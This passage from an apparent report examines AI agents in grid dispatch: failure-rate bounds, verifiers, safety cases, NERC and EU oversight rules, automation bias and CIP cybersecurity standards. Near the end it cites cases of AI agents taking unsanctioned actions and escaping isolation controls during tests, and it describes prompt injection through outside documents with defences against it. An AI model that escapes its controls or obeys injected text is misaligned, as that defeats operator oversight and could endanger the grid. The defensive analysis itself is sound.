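| Flawless record | Upper bound on the failure rate | The same rate in five-minute dispatch |
|---|---|---|
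| 10 repairs by Opus 4.8 | 26% | 27,000 failures a year |
| 41 new cases solved by Cursor's agent | 7% | 7,400 a year |
| 3 months of dispatch | 0.011% | 12 a year |
| 1 year of dispatch | 0.0029% | 3 a year |
| 30 years of dispatch | 0.000095% | 1 a decade |

The first two rows only illustrate how little a short test can prove, because repairing a plant model is very different from making a dispatch decision. In the last row, an operator would need 30 years without an unsafe decision to show that the system makes fewer than one per decade, and a single unsafe decision during that time would raise the requirement to about 47 years.

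These figures cover the language model and verifier together. Estimating the two parts separately is faster but less reliable. If the model makes one unsafe proposal per 1,000 intervals, it makes about 105 a year. In Rafy's simulation with load measurements off by up to 20%, the verifier approved 5.63% of unsafe actions, which would mean about six releases a year. With line ratings 20% too high, there would be about 32. Keeping releases below one a decade at the 5.63% rate would limit the model to about one unsafe proposal every seven months.

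With an exact grid model, the verifier blocked all 421 unsafe proposals, but its miss rate could still be as high as 0.7%. At 105 unsafe proposals a year, it could release as many as seven or eight a decade.

### No grid rule names an acceptable rate

One unsafe decision per decade is only a working target. Neither NERC's standards nor the EU's System Operation Guideline appears to name an acceptable rate of unsafe decisions by dispatch software, and the AI Act leaves such thresholds to the provider. American planners have a well-known target of building enough power plants that a shortage cuts off customers on no more than one day in ten years, but it doesn't cover software errors.

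Other industries are more specific. IEC 61508, the general international standard for safety-related electronic systems, has four levels. For a system that works continuously, the lowest level requires fewer than $10^{-5}$ dangerous failures per hour. The working target of one failure per decade is $1.1\times10^{-5}$ per hour, so it would narrowly miss even that level.

The difficulty of proving low failure rates has been familiar since computers started flying aircraft. Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultrahigh Dependability for Software-Based Systems*, asked what someone with no prior opinion about a system's failure rate should conclude after a flawless period $t$. The chance of a further flawless period $s$ is

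$$P(\text{no failure during } s)=\frac{t}{t+s}.$$

After one flawless year, the chance of another is therefore 1/2, and the chance of ten more is 1/11. An engineer with good reasons to trust the design could be more confident, but most of that confidence would come from those reasons rather than from the flawless year.

If a system fails only when two separately written programs both fail, multiplying the programs' individual failure rates gives the system's failure rate only if the programs fail independently. Butler and Finelli (1993) argued in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* that demonstrating this independence takes about as much testing as measuring the system's failure rate directly. The same objection applies to multiplying a language model's error rate by a verifier's miss rate.

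### Why the sums are too optimistic

Suppose a tenth of the model's unsafe proposals come from wrong grid data that the verifier also uses, and the verifier approves all of these. If it approves 5.63% of the rest, unsafe releases rise from six a year to about 16. Tests with random unsafe actions would not reveal this, because those actions are unrelated to errors in the data.

Failures also come in clusters, so the bound of three failures a year after one flawless year is better read as three episodes, each of which can contain many bad decisions. TenneT's measurement in 2019 stayed frozen for 44 hours, or 528 five-minute intervals. A language model that relied on such a reading could repeat the same mistake hundreds of times.

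Most intervals are also too easy to test the system much, so good results from a mild year are weak evidence of how it would perform in a bad one. Suppose a grid is under severe stress for 20 hours a year, or 240 intervals, and the system has a 1 in 200 chance of making an unsafe decision in each one. It would still have a 30% chance of getting through the year without a failure. That chance would probably be higher if the stressed intervals all fell within one heat wave, because they would be so similar.

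The count has to start again when a vendor replaces the model. Even if the old model ran for two years without an unsafe decision, the upper bound would only have fallen to 1.5 unsafe decisions a year. Some evidence about an unchanged verifier carries over, but the new model may make different mistakes, and the verifier may miss more of them. Updates can also arrive unannounced. PowerAgentBench-Dyn lists updates to hosted models among the reasons an agent may act differently on an identical task.

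The calculations may also be too pessimistic because most unsafe decisions do no harm. A line can usually carry a modest overload for several minutes, and the next dispatch may correct it. This suggests setting separate targets for different consequences. A regulator might tolerate a few short overloads a year but hardly any actions that split the grid. Showing that the more serious failures are that rare would take even more evidence.

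### One model in many control rooms

If several control rooms used the same system, they could pool their records, and thirty of them would collect 30 years of operation in one year. Pooling helps most with faults in the shared software. It helps less with wrong line ratings, because each operator has its own grid model. A single heat wave or winter storm can also affect many of the control rooms at once, so their records would not be fully independent.

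Sharing a system also creates a danger that no operator can measure alone. Suppose 20 European transmission system operators each make one unsafe decision per decade, at random times. Two would make one in the same five-minute interval about once in 55,000 years. But if a faulty model update causes the decisions, all 20 could happen in the same interval, and each operator would still have a record of only one unsafe decision per decade.

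The combined effect could be much worse than that of 20 separate mistakes. If each operator scheduled 300 MW too little generation, the total shortfall would be 6,000 MW, twice the sudden loss of 3,000 MW that Continental Europe's fastest frequency reserves are meant to cover. Each operator's verifier could still approve its own schedule, because a 300 MW shortfall might not overload any line in that operator's area.

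Using models from different vendors would help, though perhaps less than hoped. In Trashchenkov's main comparison, three agents with different underlying models all failed the same storage-scheduling task in the same way. Staggering updates would also help, since the first control rooms to update could discover a fault before the others installed it. Somebody would also have to know which control rooms share a model, and NERC and ENTSO-E are better placed to collect this information than any single operator.

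### Evidence that takes less than 30 years

Replaying past disturbances concentrates testing on the intervals when unsafe decisions are most likely. Suppose an operator has 20 serious disturbances a year and expects unsafe decisions only during them. To stay below one failure per decade, the system must fail in fewer than one in 200 disturbances, and showing this takes 600 flawless replays. A single operator would need 30 years to record 600 disturbances, so it would have to use other operators' archives or create variations of its own cases.

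A replay is also limited because the recorded data reflect what the operators did. If the language model proposes something else, only a simulator can calculate what would have happened next.

Simulator tests can cover decades of operation. At 20 seconds per decision, 30 years of five-minute intervals would take about two years on one copy of the system, or a little over a week on 100 copies. Trashchenkov's benchmark includes a program that generates new cases from a secret starting number, and a regulator could use a similar program to produce a test that no vendor had seen. The results would still cover only the physics in the simulator. For example, a simulator that didn't model voltage would not have revealed the danger in Spain in 2025, even if the system had handled all three million intervals without error.

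The program that checks the answers can be wrong too. In one of Trashchenkov's cases, three agents correctly agreed on which section of a network had a fault, but the checker wrongly rejected their answers because of an off-by-one error. Self-tests had missed the error because the reference solver used the same function. Trashchenkov recommends investigating whenever every agent fails in the same way. For a dispatch system, it would also make sense to use a simulator from a different developer than the verifier's, with separately checked grid data.

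Stress-testing the verifier is probably the best value for money. Engineers can feed it unsafe proposals directly, along with frozen measurements, wrong ratings and missing contingencies, without waiting for a language model to make a mistake. They should use physics to choose many of these cases. In the double-outage search, starting with heavily loaded lines found more than six times as many of the worst cases as picking pairs at random. But deliberately difficult cases don't show the failure rate in ordinary operation, so engineers also need a representative set.

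Testing the model and the verifier separately would take about 6,000 tests instead of three million intervals, but combining the results assumes that the two fail independently. About 3,000 flawless proposals would show that the model makes fewer than one unsafe proposal per 1,000 intervals. Blocking all of 3,000 unsafe test proposals would show that the verifier misses fewer than one in 1,000. Multiplying the two rates gives about one unsafe release per decade. Butler and Finelli's objection to assuming independence still applies. Testing the verifier on the kinds of mistakes the model actually makes would reduce the problem, as would giving the two separate data sources, but neither would prove that they fail independently.

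### A structured safety case

Since no single test is enough, an operator needs a way to combine different kinds of evidence. The nuclear and rail industries often do this with a safety case, a written argument that a system is safe enough for a stated use under stated conditions. It divides the main claim into smaller ones and gives evidence for each, so a reviewer can see which claims depend on measurements and which on judgment.

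Redwater, the fictional balancing authority, might claim that its agent will cause fewer than one unsafe dispatch per decade. It would then have to show that every command passes through the verifier, and could support this by trying to bypass the verifier. To show that the verifier's data are accurate, Redwater would need audits of line ratings and comparisons with independent measurements. Replays and simulations could support the claim that the agent rarely proposes anything unsafe. Redwater would also have to explain what happens when the verifier is unavailable, and which changes would make the evidence out of date.

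The claim about data would probably be the weakest. Simulations cannot show that a line rating in the database is correct, however many run without error, because they use that rating as an input. A good safety case would make this reliance on the database obvious, and a reviewer could ask Redwater to spend its next month inspecting lines instead of running another million simulations.

In *Human-Supervised Artificial Intelligence Researchers in Electric Power Systems*, Meng, Liu and colleagues (2026), from the research institute of China Southern Power Grid, want researchers to keep failed runs and rejected assumptions along with the final results. If Redwater ran 20 simulation campaigns and reported only the flawless one, for example, the $3/n$ bound would be meaningless. Meng, Liu and colleagues also argue that general demonstrations of research agents don't settle how much authority an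 agent should have in power-system work.

A safety case can miss serious dangers when its writers assume from the start that the system is safe. In 2006, a fire destroyed a British Nimrod aircraft over Afghanistan and killed all 14 people on board. Charles Haddon-Cave's *The Nimrod Review* (2009) found that the aircraft's safety case had missed the dangers it should have identified, partly because people widely assumed the aircraft was safe anyway. A regulator should therefore have someone outside the project look for flaws in the safety case, and give that person access to the simulator and the verifier.

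A safety case can also limit what has to be proved. If the verifier let Redwater's agent change the dispatch by at most 50 MW in total before a dispatcher reviewed the result, most mistakes would be small enough for automatic generation control to correct. An upper bound of three mistakes a year might then be acceptable, and one year without a mistake could support it. That year would be far too little evidence for an agent that could open any line on the grid.

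## What the human operator must still decide

Redwater's 50 MW limit helps only if the dispatcher who reviews the agent's changes would notice a bad one. NERC's standards put a person in that position through definitions, a certificate and rules for giving orders, but are much less specific about how carefully that person must review the changes.

### Who can give a command

NERC's glossary defines a System Operator as an individual at the control center of a balancing authority, transmission operator or reliability coordinator who operates the high-voltage grid in real time or directs its operation. An Operating Instruction is a "command by operating personnel" to change or preserve the state, status, output or input of part of that grid. This definition, which FERC approved in 2015, expressly excludes general information and discussion of possible options. A language model isn't an individual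 or a member of staff, so on a plain reading it can contribute to the discussion but can't issue an Operating Instruction.

NERC's *Operating Personnel Credentials* (PER-003) requires every real-time operating position to be staffed by someone with a valid NERC certificate. For a balancing authority like Redwater, the certificate must cover balancing, emergencies, system operations and scheduled transfers between areas. It need not cover voltage control or transmission operations. If Redwater's agent began to propose switching, the dispatchers might be approving actions they have never had to show they understand.

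A footnote to the standard lets uncertified staff, such as trainees, do this work only under the direct supervision of a certified operator at the same position, who keeps "ultimate responsibility" for it. The footnote refers to personnel, so a utility would have a weak argument for treating an agent like a trainee. But it does suggest that, inside the control room, the supervising operator would be responsible for the agent's work. Any penalty would still fall on the utility, because the standard binds organizations.

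NERC's *Operating Personnel Communications Protocols*, or COM-002, governs how operators give and receive Operating Instructions. When one person gives another a spoken instruction, the receiver repeats it, and the issuer either confirms the repetition or gives the instruction again. The utility must train operators in these protocols before they issue their first instruction, and must assess at least once a year whether operators follow them. NERC (2014) wanted the same protocols in all conditions, with no tolerance for skipping the repetition in an emergency.

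Repeating an instruction back catches mishearing, but not a mistake in the instruction itself. If an agent drafts an instruction for 40 MW instead of 400 and the dispatcher reads out 40, the plant operator will repeat 40 and the dispatcher will confirm it. An alert plant operator might question the number, but the standard doesn't rely on that.

### Drafting, approving and sending

Suppose Redwater's agent proposes raising a gas plant's output from 250 to 310 MW. If the agent only drafts the instruction and the dispatcher telephones the plant, the arrangement fits the rules easily, because the draft is a possible option and the call is the Operating Instruction.

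If the dispatcher clicks "approve" and software sends the message, the click is probably still a command by operating personnel, since the definition doesn't specify how a person has to give one. But the plant no longer has to repeat the instruction, because COM-002 requires repetition only for spoken instructions between two people. The standard requires no confirmation for a written instruction to a single plant. For a written instruction to several recipients, it requires confirmation that at least one of them received it.

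An operator can also click to approve an action with very little thought. *Generative AI for Grid Operations* (Kroposki) shows the eGridGPT project's alarm tool presenting an operator with three yes-or-no questions: whether to restart a communication link, rerun a power flow, and redispatch because frequency is falling. Rerunning a power flow changes nothing on the grid, while redispatch changes the output of power plants, but the questions look the same. An operator used to answering "yes" to harmless questions is badly prepared to judge a redispatch.

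If the agent sends the message itself, no person has given a command, so the message doesn't seem to be an Operating Instruction. The standard IRO-001-4 requires a utility to comply with its reliability coordinator's Operating Instructions unless compliance is physically impossible or would violate safety, equipment, regulatory or statutory requirements. A utility that received a message from a coordinator's agent could therefore argue, even during an emergency, that it had no duty to comply.

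The same standard, as NERC filed it with FERC, also lets the coordinator take "direct actions" without instructing anyone, and it doesn't explicitly require a person to carry them out. This wording is probably the best basis for active control, as long as certified operators still staff the desk. None of these standards clearly forbids active control, but nobody wrote them with an agent in mind.

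### Signals that already act alone

Grid operators have used automatic commands for decades, so a rule that a person must approve every change in output would shut down modern dispatch. In Texas, the operator at the real-time desk monitors the dispatch program and responds to errors in the weather and load forecasts (ERCOT, 2025).

Although these signals have long been in use, rules differ on whether they legally count as instructions. ERCOT's *Power Operations Bulletin # 756* (2016) treated "Dispatch Instructions" and Operating Instructions as synonyms and required recipients to repeat both back, as they would in spoken communication. That requirement can hardly have covered the optimizer's electronic targets, because nobody could repeat back hundreds of them every five minutes. An old Western Australian procedure in the archive of AEMO, the Australian market operator, counted an electronic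 control signal to a power plant as a dispatch instruction in its own right. NERC's wording refers to commands by personnel, in speech or writing, so it seems to exclude such signals.

The precedent of automatic generation control establishes that software may change plants' output without a separate human decision each time, but it leaves open whether a language model may. With automatic generation control, people made the decision in advance when they chose the formula and set aside the reserve it can use. Telling an agent to "keep the lines within their limits" leaves most of the decision to the agent. A verifier rules out some actions, but many others can pass it, including expensive or pointless ones.

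Operators also have procedures for when the conventional software is inadequate or fails. After a sudden loss of more than 450 MW of generation, ERCOT (2025) has them run the dispatch program manually or apply an offset as needed, and ensure that frequency recovers within 15 minutes. ERCOT (2026) also revised its procedure for failures of the dispatch and frequency-control programs, effective September 1. If an agent had active control, dispatchers would need a similar procedure and would need to have practiced it.

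### NERC's advice on AI

A November 2024 NERC white paper on AI in real-time operations says that operators should have the final input. It also describes how operators who have seen many good recommendations can come to accept the next one without much thought. This habit undermines the operator's role, because an operator who approves out of habit still gives the final input but isn't really deciding.

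The white paper's recommendations are guidance, so an auditor couldn't cite a utility for ignoring them. NERC does not appear to have revised the paper since. At a March session for the industry, Texas RE (2026), the regional entity for the ERCOT grid, presented examples of AI in grid operations and ways to mitigate the risks. CIGRE, an international association of power engineers, said in a report on AI in control rooms that with less human oversight, people may understand less about how AI-driven outcomes affect operations.

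### How often people catch the machine's mistakes

Few published experiments seem to have tested grid operators for automation bias, so most of the evidence comes from aviation and medicine, and it is fairly discouraging.

In *Does Automation Bias Decision-Making?* (1999), Skitka, Mosier and Burdick had students monitor gauges in a simulated flight task, some with an automated aid and some without. When the aid failed to announce an event, students using it responded correctly 59% of the time, compared with 97% for students without it. When the aid recommended something wrong, students followed it about 65% of the time, although reliable gauges in front of them contradicted it.

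Wrong suggestions can mislead professionals as well as students, though experience helps. Dratsch and colleagues (2023), in *Automation Bias in Mammography*, had 27 radiologists classify 50 mammograms with suggestions that supposedly came from an AI system, some of which were deliberately wrong. The most experienced radiologists chose the correct category 82% of the time when the suggestion was right, but only 46% when it was wrong. For the least experienced, accuracy fell from 80% to 20%.

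In *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*, Qazi and colleagues (2025) gave 44 doctors in Pakistan six written cases and optional advice from GPT-4o. For half of the doctors, the advice contained planted errors in three of the cases. These doctors scored 73% on diagnostic reasoning, compared with 85% for those with error-free advice, even though all 44 had taken a course on using AI. Because the researchers planted the errors, a newer model wouldn't change this result much. A newer model would make fewer errors, but that could make people less alert to them.

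These percentages don't apply directly to a control room. Dispatchers work in teams, know their own grid well and can call a neighboring operator. But they also work at night, under time pressure, and with a verifier that has already marked the proposal as safe, which might make them trust the proposal even more.

### Reviewing proposals in five minutes

If the agent and verifier need 30 seconds of each five-minute interval, and the dispatcher needs 90 seconds to read a proposal, look at the affected lines and check the outage notices, the dispatcher has time for three careful reviews per interval while doing nothing else. Ten proposals would take 15 minutes. PJM's 2.5-second approvals were reasonable for an optimizer whose output dispatchers knew well, but 2.5 seconds isn't enough time to check whether a language model has overlooked something.

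The rarity of errors is an even bigger problem. One of the earlier estimates for an agent with a verifier was about six unsafe releases a year, or one in 17,500 intervals. A dispatcher who works 180 twelve-hour shifts a year and reviews one proposal per interval would see about 26,000 proposals, of which one or two would be unsafe. To cut unsafe releases from six a year to one a decade, Redwater's dispatchers would have to catch 59 out of every 60.

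People are bad at finding things they rarely see. Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner (2005), in *Rare Items Often Missed in Visual Searches*, asked volunteers to look for tools in cluttered pictures that resembled luggage X-rays. The volunteers missed 7% of the tools when half of the pictures contained one, but 30% when only one in a hundred did. Redwater's unsafe proposals would be about 175 times rarer than that. Dispatchers would very likely show some of the same effect, even though dispatch isn't a visual search.

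A human approval step shouldn't get much credit in a safety case unless the operator has measured how well it works. It also makes sense to send dispatchers fewer proposals. If software could release small, easily reversed changes within a fixed limit, dispatchers would have time to examine the rest properly. This may well be safer than approving everything by hand, though it looks less cautious because it gives the agent some active control.

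### Remedies

Showing dispatchers the right numbers is probably the easiest remedy. They can check a statement such as "line 12 would reach 97% of its limit if line 9 failed", whereas a green tick only encourages them to agree. *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making* (Vasconcelos et al., 2023) reports five studies with 731 people, mainly on solving mazes. Explanations reduced overreliance when they made checking the AI's answer much easier than solving the task alone. A fluent paragraph from the agent about why its plan is safe doesn't make checking much easier. The numbers should come from the verifier, and the display should mark any reading that is old or estimated.

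A stronger measure is to make dispatchers think before they see the model's recommendation, for example by choosing which plant's output they would change. *To Trust or to Think* (Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos, 2021) tested several such designs with 199 people. The designs reduced overreliance more than simple explanations did, but people liked the most effective ones least. In a control room, this step would take time and annoy staff, so it would suit a few serious actions, such as opening a major line, better than every change of output.

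A second person's approval is often not an independent check. In *Automation Bias and Errors: Are Crews Better Than Individuals?* (2000), Skitka, Mosier and colleagues found that two-person crews missed unannounced events and followed wrong advice as often as people working alone. If both dispatchers look at the same screen, the second mostly confirms that the first has read it. The second person's check would be better if it used a different source, such as the neighboring operator's flow measurements. A comparison of separate sources finally exposed TenneT's frozen measurement in 2019.

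Some evidence supports training with planted errors. In *Misuse of Automated Decision Aids* (2008), Bahner, Hüper and Manzey had 24 people run a simulated process plant with an aid that diagnosed faults. Those who had seen the aid fail during training checked its later advice more thoroughly, though still not completely. Grid operators already have the equipment for such training. FERC's *North American Electric Reliability Corporation; Order Approving Reliability Standard* (2014) cites earlier directives to use simulators in training at organizations that control a significant share of load and generation, and to find out whether meaningful measures of training effectiveness were feasible. The share of planted errors that dispatchers catch would be one such measure.

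A grid operator could plant errors in the agent's proposals during real shifts too, as airports do when they insert fake weapons into luggage X-rays. The software would have to block these proposals even if the dispatcher approved them. At one planted error per shift, each dispatcher would see about 180 errors a year instead of one or two, which should also make real ones easier to spot. The planted errors need to resemble the agent's actual mistakes, because dispatchers would soon learn to recognize obvious fakes, such as a request for a generator to produce twice its maximum output.

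Regular manual operation keeps dispatchers able to work without the agent, and it may make them better at supervising it. *Effects of Adaptive Task Allocation on Monitoring of Automated Systems* (Parasuraman, Mouloua and Molloy, 1996) reports that people who took over an automated task for ten minutes in the middle of a flight simulation detected significantly more automation failures afterwards than people whose task had stayed automated.

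The evidence on lost skills is recent and less certain. *Endoscopist Deskilling Risk After Exposure to Artificial Intelligence in Colonoscopy* (Budzyń et al., 2025) examined four Polish clinics. Before the clinics introduced AI, doctors found at least one precancerous growth in 28.4% of examinations. Afterwards, they found at least one in 22.4% of the examinations they did without AI. The study compared two periods instead of assigning doctors at random, so other changes could explain part of the drop. Still, one shift a month without the agent would be a simple precaution for Redwater, and some of those shifts should fall on busy days.

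### What Article 14 requires

Article 14 of the EU AI Act comes closer to addressing these questions than any NERC standard. It requires the provider to design a high-risk system so that people can oversee it effectively while it is in use. They must be able to understand the system's limits, watch for anomalies, interpret its output correctly, override or reverse that output, and stay aware of automation bias. When they stop the system, it must halt in a safe state.

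If Valmark treats its redispatch adviser as high-risk, an "approve" button alone would probably not be enough. A dispatcher who gets ten proposals every five minutes can reject any of them but doesn't have time to find a reason to. The word "effectively" in Article 14 gives an authority grounds to object to that. But the article sets no minimum review time and no share of errors that people must catch. Being aware of automation bias also does little to prevent it, as the doctors in Pakistan showed.

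The Act requires two people to confirm a result separately only for remote biometric identification. It has no such rule for critical infrastructure, although a wrong switching command could affect far more people than a mistaken face match. Given the results with two-person crews, applying the rule to dispatch would help only if the second person used different data.

Valmark would also have to work out what reversing an action and stopping the adviser mean on a grid. It can return a power plant to its old output within minutes, but it can't undo an outage customers have already suffered. When the adviser stops, a dispatcher soon has to take over, so stopping it is only safe if someone on shift can still do the job.

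## Cybersecurity, access and model updates under the CIP standards

A dispatcher who supervises an agent sees its proposals, but not who logged in to its server, edited its instructions or installed a new version. In North America, NERC's Critical Infrastructure Protection (CIP) standards regulate such access and changes for the computers that run the grid, much as the European cybersecurity code does for TSOs. The standards are mandatory, and NERC wrote nearly all of them before language models were in common use. They impose heavy duties on software that counts as part of the control system and few on other software, so a utility first has to determine whether its agent counts.

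### The 15-minute test

The basic category is the BES Cyber Asset, where BES stands for bulk electric system, meaning the high-voltage grid and the larger power plants. A computer or program qualifies if its loss, degradation or misuse would, within 15 minutes, harm equipment or systems that reliable operation depends on. It qualifies even if spare equipment would take over. FERC approved an updated definition in March 2026, mainly to accommodate virtual machines. The new version appears to keep the 15-minute test.

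Utilities group these assets into BES Cyber Systems and rate each system's impact as high, medium or low. FERC explained in 2013 that the rating determines which requirements apply, and noted in 2026 that most systems are low-impact and face fewer requirements. But a balancing authority that controls at least 3,000 MW of generation has a high-impact control center, so Redwater, with peak demand of 6,000 MW, almost certainly has one.

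An agent that sends commands easily meets the test, because anyone who misused it could change a plant's output within minutes. The verifier also meets it, because it is authorized to issue commands. An attacker who controlled the agent could keep submitting proposals until the verifier wrongly approved one, so Redwater's case would be weak if it argued that the verifier makes the agent harmless.

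A model that only advises is harder to classify. Tom Alrich, who has blogged about the CIP standards since 2013, argues in Energy Central's *Why not let AI operate the power grid?* that a model advising an authorized person has no impact within 15 minutes, so none of the CIP requirements apply to it. That seems right for a tool that searches procedures, but doubtful for Redwater's agent, because 15 minutes is three dispatch cycles. If, at 14:00, a misused agent proposed a forecast correction that was wrong by 300 MW and the dispatcher approved it within seconds, plants could be moving to the wrong targets well before 14:15.

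Counting everything a dispatcher consults would include weather websites, so a more useful test is whether the dispatcher would notice the error from another source in time. By that test, as under the AI Act, an alarm summary would probably count only if it replaced the full alarm list. The utility makes this decision itself, and an auditor may not review it for years.

### Where the model may run

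CIP-005 requires utilities to put networked high- and medium-impact systems inside an electronic security perimeter, a boundary that traffic can cross only at controlled points. Other computers on the network inside the perimeter become Protected Cyber Assets and must meet many of the same requirements, because an attacker could use them to reach those systems. An adviser on a server inside the perimeter would therefore come under the CIP standards even if it failed the 15-minute test.

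Redwater could instead run the adviser outside the perimeter and send it a copy of the data. In December 2025, CISA and ASD's ACSC, the American and Australian cybersecurity agencies, recommended this arrangement in joint guidance with agencies from five other countries. They advise pushing data out of the control network so that the AI system has no standing connection into it. The adviser's proposals would still have to get back into the network. A dispatcher could retype them, which risks typing errors, or a gateway could accept only messages in a fixed format and pass them to the verifier.

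A model in a vendor's cloud is a bigger problem. The current standards assume that the utility owns and controls the hardware, according to *Rethinking CIP Compliance for Cloud and Emerging Technologies* (2026), by the law firm Morgan Lewis. Utilities may now keep sensitive system information in the cloud. But in *The power industry needs a new path to the cloud*, Alrich explains that utilities with high- or medium-impact systems effectively can't use it for several other important purposes, because they couldn't prove compliance with many requirements. For instance, Redwater would have to show who can physically reach the servers running its agent, even though the vendor may move the work between data centers. The March 2026 revisions don't solve this. The equipment maker GE Vernova asked for them to address cloud services, but FERC (2026) ruled the subject out of scope.

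For now, an agent that acts would have to run on Redwater's own hardware, which excludes models available only through their developers' services. An agent that only advises could run in the cloud, but Redwater would have to protect the data it sends there. For example, a prompt that describes the control network may contain information that the CIP standards require utilities to protect.

NERC is working on a "100-series" of standards as an alternative to the existing ones. Utilities could choose between the two for each system, so Redwater could keep its EMS under the old standards and put a rented model under the new ones. The new standards would set objectives, such as restricting access to those with an operational need, and let utilities choose the controls. A separate standard would divide responsibility between the utility and the cloud provider. Morgan Lewis gives the end of 2027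 as the target for completion and warns that utilities may depend on their providers for evidence of compliance. NERC was still collecting informal comments in August 2026, according to *CIP Roadmap* (Buchanan, 2026).

### Should an agent hold operator access?

CIP-004 covers people with access to high- and medium-impact systems. They need security training, an identity check, a seven-year criminal history check, and authorization based on need. How the standard applies to an AI agent is now in dispute.

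Alrich describes a discussion in which several well-known people in grid security considered how the CIP standards could allow AI. They suggested this would require something like treating agents as cleared staff. Alrich rejects this completely. He argues that people can accept a risky technology if they can assess the risk beforehand and the supplier can fix serious faults, and that a language model meets neither condition. Nobody can tell by inspecting a model whether it will ever invent an emergency and disconnect a line. If it does, the supplier can block that particular behavior but can't be sure it won't return in a slightly different form.

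A reasonable counterargument is that agents may get access anyway, most likely through a dispatcher's account, and the logs would then show the dispatcher's name. Giving an agent its own identity, minimal rights and an expiry date would be safer. In Ampyx Cyber's *AI Change Management for Utilities*, the security consultant Keirsten Brager asks utilities who has authorized access, "human or non-human", and where an agent can inherit a user's privileges. She argues that existing change management offers a model for governing agents. CISA and its partners also want AI systems to be identified in the logs separately from ordinary users and machines.

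Alrich is right about the background check, because a criminal-record search reveals nothing about a language model and passing a training course would reveal little more. But his demand for "100% certainty" goes too far, because no control-room software meets it, as the hidden fault in FirstEnergy's alarm program showed. The worst an agent could do is a better basis for the decision, and a verifier and a cap on megawatts can limit that.

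The two sides may also be arguing about the wrong standard. Utilities govern automatic generation control through rules on accounts, networks and changes rather than rules on staff, and they could treat an agent the same way. CIP-004 would then matter for the people who can edit the agent's prompt or add to its tools, since they could influence dispatch without being dispatchers.

Recent incidents outside the power sector are a reason to limit an agent's access. Brager cites a UK AI Security Institute report in which agents took unsanctioned actions in 10 of 122 cybersecurity test runs. She also cites an OpenAI report on models that got around isolation controls during an evaluation and ran code on another company's systems. Both cases involved hacking exercises, so the 8% rate in the British tests can't be applied to dispatch. But a verifier's guarantee holds only if every command passes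 through it, and these agents found routes that their operators believed were closed. Redwater should test its network boundary assuming the agent may look for a way around it.

### What suppliers have to disclose

CIP-013 requires utilities to have a plan for managing supplier risk when they buy high- or medium-impact systems. The plan must cover, among other things, notice of security incidents, disclosure of known vulnerabilities, and the vendor's remote access. A new model version that makes worse proposals is neither an incident nor a vulnerability in the usual sense, so the vendor could leave it unreported without violating the plan.

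CISA and its partners go further, wanting vendors to disclose any indication that their AI can give improper advice or take inappropriate action. They also recommend contracts that require details of AI features, and want operators to be able to switch those features off. For Redwater, the most valuable terms would be advance notice of a new model and continued access to the old one, so that it could test the replacement and go back if necessary. It would have to negotiate these itself, because the CIP standards don't dictate contract terms.

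### When the model changes

CIP-010, the standard for configuration changes, is in transition. The older text requires a baseline of each system's operating system, other software and versions, open network ports and security patches. The utility must authorize and document any change from the baseline.

The new text, NERC's *CIP-010-5*, instead requires authorization when a change alters the behavior of a cybersecurity control under CIP-005 or CIP-007, "as defined by the Responsible Entity". These controls include the network perimeter, malware protection, security logs and passwords. Under NERC's implementation plan, it becomes mandatory on July 1, 2028, but utilities could adopt it from late November 2026.

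The agent's proposal can be written as

$$u=M(\hat x,p,D),$$

where $M$ is the language model, $\hat x$ the estimated state of the grid, $p$ the prompt with its standing instructions, and $D$ the store of documents it can consult. A change to $M$, $p$ or $D$ can change the proposal $u$ while every security control stays the same. The table shows how the two texts would probably apply if Redwater's agent came under CIP-010.

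| Change | Older text, with a baseline | CIP-010-5 |
|---|---|---|
| Redwater installs a new model on its own server | Registers as a new software version | Probably registers as a software update |
| The vendor replaces a model in its cloud | Doesn't register | Doesn't register |
| Staff edit the prompt | Registers only if Redwater counts the prompt as custom software | Doesn't register unless a security control depends on the prompt |
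| Staff add a document to the store | Doesn't register | Doesn't register |
| Staff give the agent a new network connection | Registers if it opens a port | Registers |

Suppose Redwater installs a new model on its own server. Because the control center is high-impact, CIP-010-5 requires staff to test the change first, either in an environment that closely resembles the live system or, with care, on the live system itself. Staff must also verify who supplied the software and that nobody has altered it, if the supplier provides a way to do so, and confirm that the affected security controls still work.

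All of these tests concern security. Engineers would check that the new model's software hadn't opened a port or stopped the logs, but they wouldn't have to run any dispatch cases. The new model could pass every test even if it made three unsafe proposals per 1,000 intervals and the old one made only one. With a verifier that misses 5.63% of unsafe proposals, unsafe releases would rise from about six a year to 18. A certification review might catch this, but only if someone decided that the new model materially affected the operators' tools.

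The other provisions of CIP-010-5 help only a little. Utilities must check high-impact systems for unauthorized changes at least every 35 days, or once in 10,080 five-minute dispatch intervals, and these checks cover security settings and software updates rather than prompts. A new high-impact system needs an active vulnerability assessment before it goes into service, but a like-for-like replacement with a previously assessed configuration does not. The examples of evidence include a record that authorizes a system to make changes automatically, which is sensible for routine security patches but risky for a language model.

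A vendor's change to a cloud model is the hardest case, because nothing on Redwater's equipment changes. Brager notes that a vendor can also turn on a new feature in a product the utility approved two years ago. She advises utilities to begin with an inventory of each AI tool, including what it connects to and how people use its output. She also asks whether utilities test, approve and document changes to models, prompts, data sources and permissions, and compare them with a known baseline.

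Redwater could set up such a baseline voluntarily. It would record the model version, prompt, documents and tools together, and replay a fixed set of dispatch cases before changing any of them. Minor document updates are too frequent for the full set, so a short test would have to suffice. A new model would need the full set and a new period of shadow operation, because its safety record would have to start again.

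Daily tests could reveal an unannounced change. Suppose the agent normally fails 2 of 50 standard cases, and one morning it fails 10. If nothing had changed, a result that bad would occur less than once in 10,000 mornings. Redwater could suspend the agent that day and ask the vendor what happened.

### Malicious instructions in documents

An operator's instructions to a language model and the documents the model reads both arrive as text, and the model can't always tell them apart. Someone who adds a sentence to one of those documents may therefore be able to influence what the model does. Security specialists call this prompt injection, and CISA and its partners list it among the risks specific to AI systems.

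Redwater's agent reads outage notices and weather reports, many of which come from outside the company. CIP-007 requires protection against malicious code, but a conventional malware scanner would let through a malicious instruction written in ordinary English, because it isn't code. Filters that look for suspicious phrases aren't dependable either, since one missed about half of the unsafe actions in Rafy's simulation.

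The verifier would still block an action that broke a limit, but not a needlessly expensive dispatch or an incomplete alarm summary.

It is safer to assume that some malicious text will get through and to limit what it can do. Redwater could have one model read outside documents, with no access to other tools, and pass on only the equipment name and the outage's start and end times. Conventional software could check those fields against the equipment list and the calendar. A false date might still pass these checks, but a hidden instruction would not, and the model that read it would have no other tools to carry it out.

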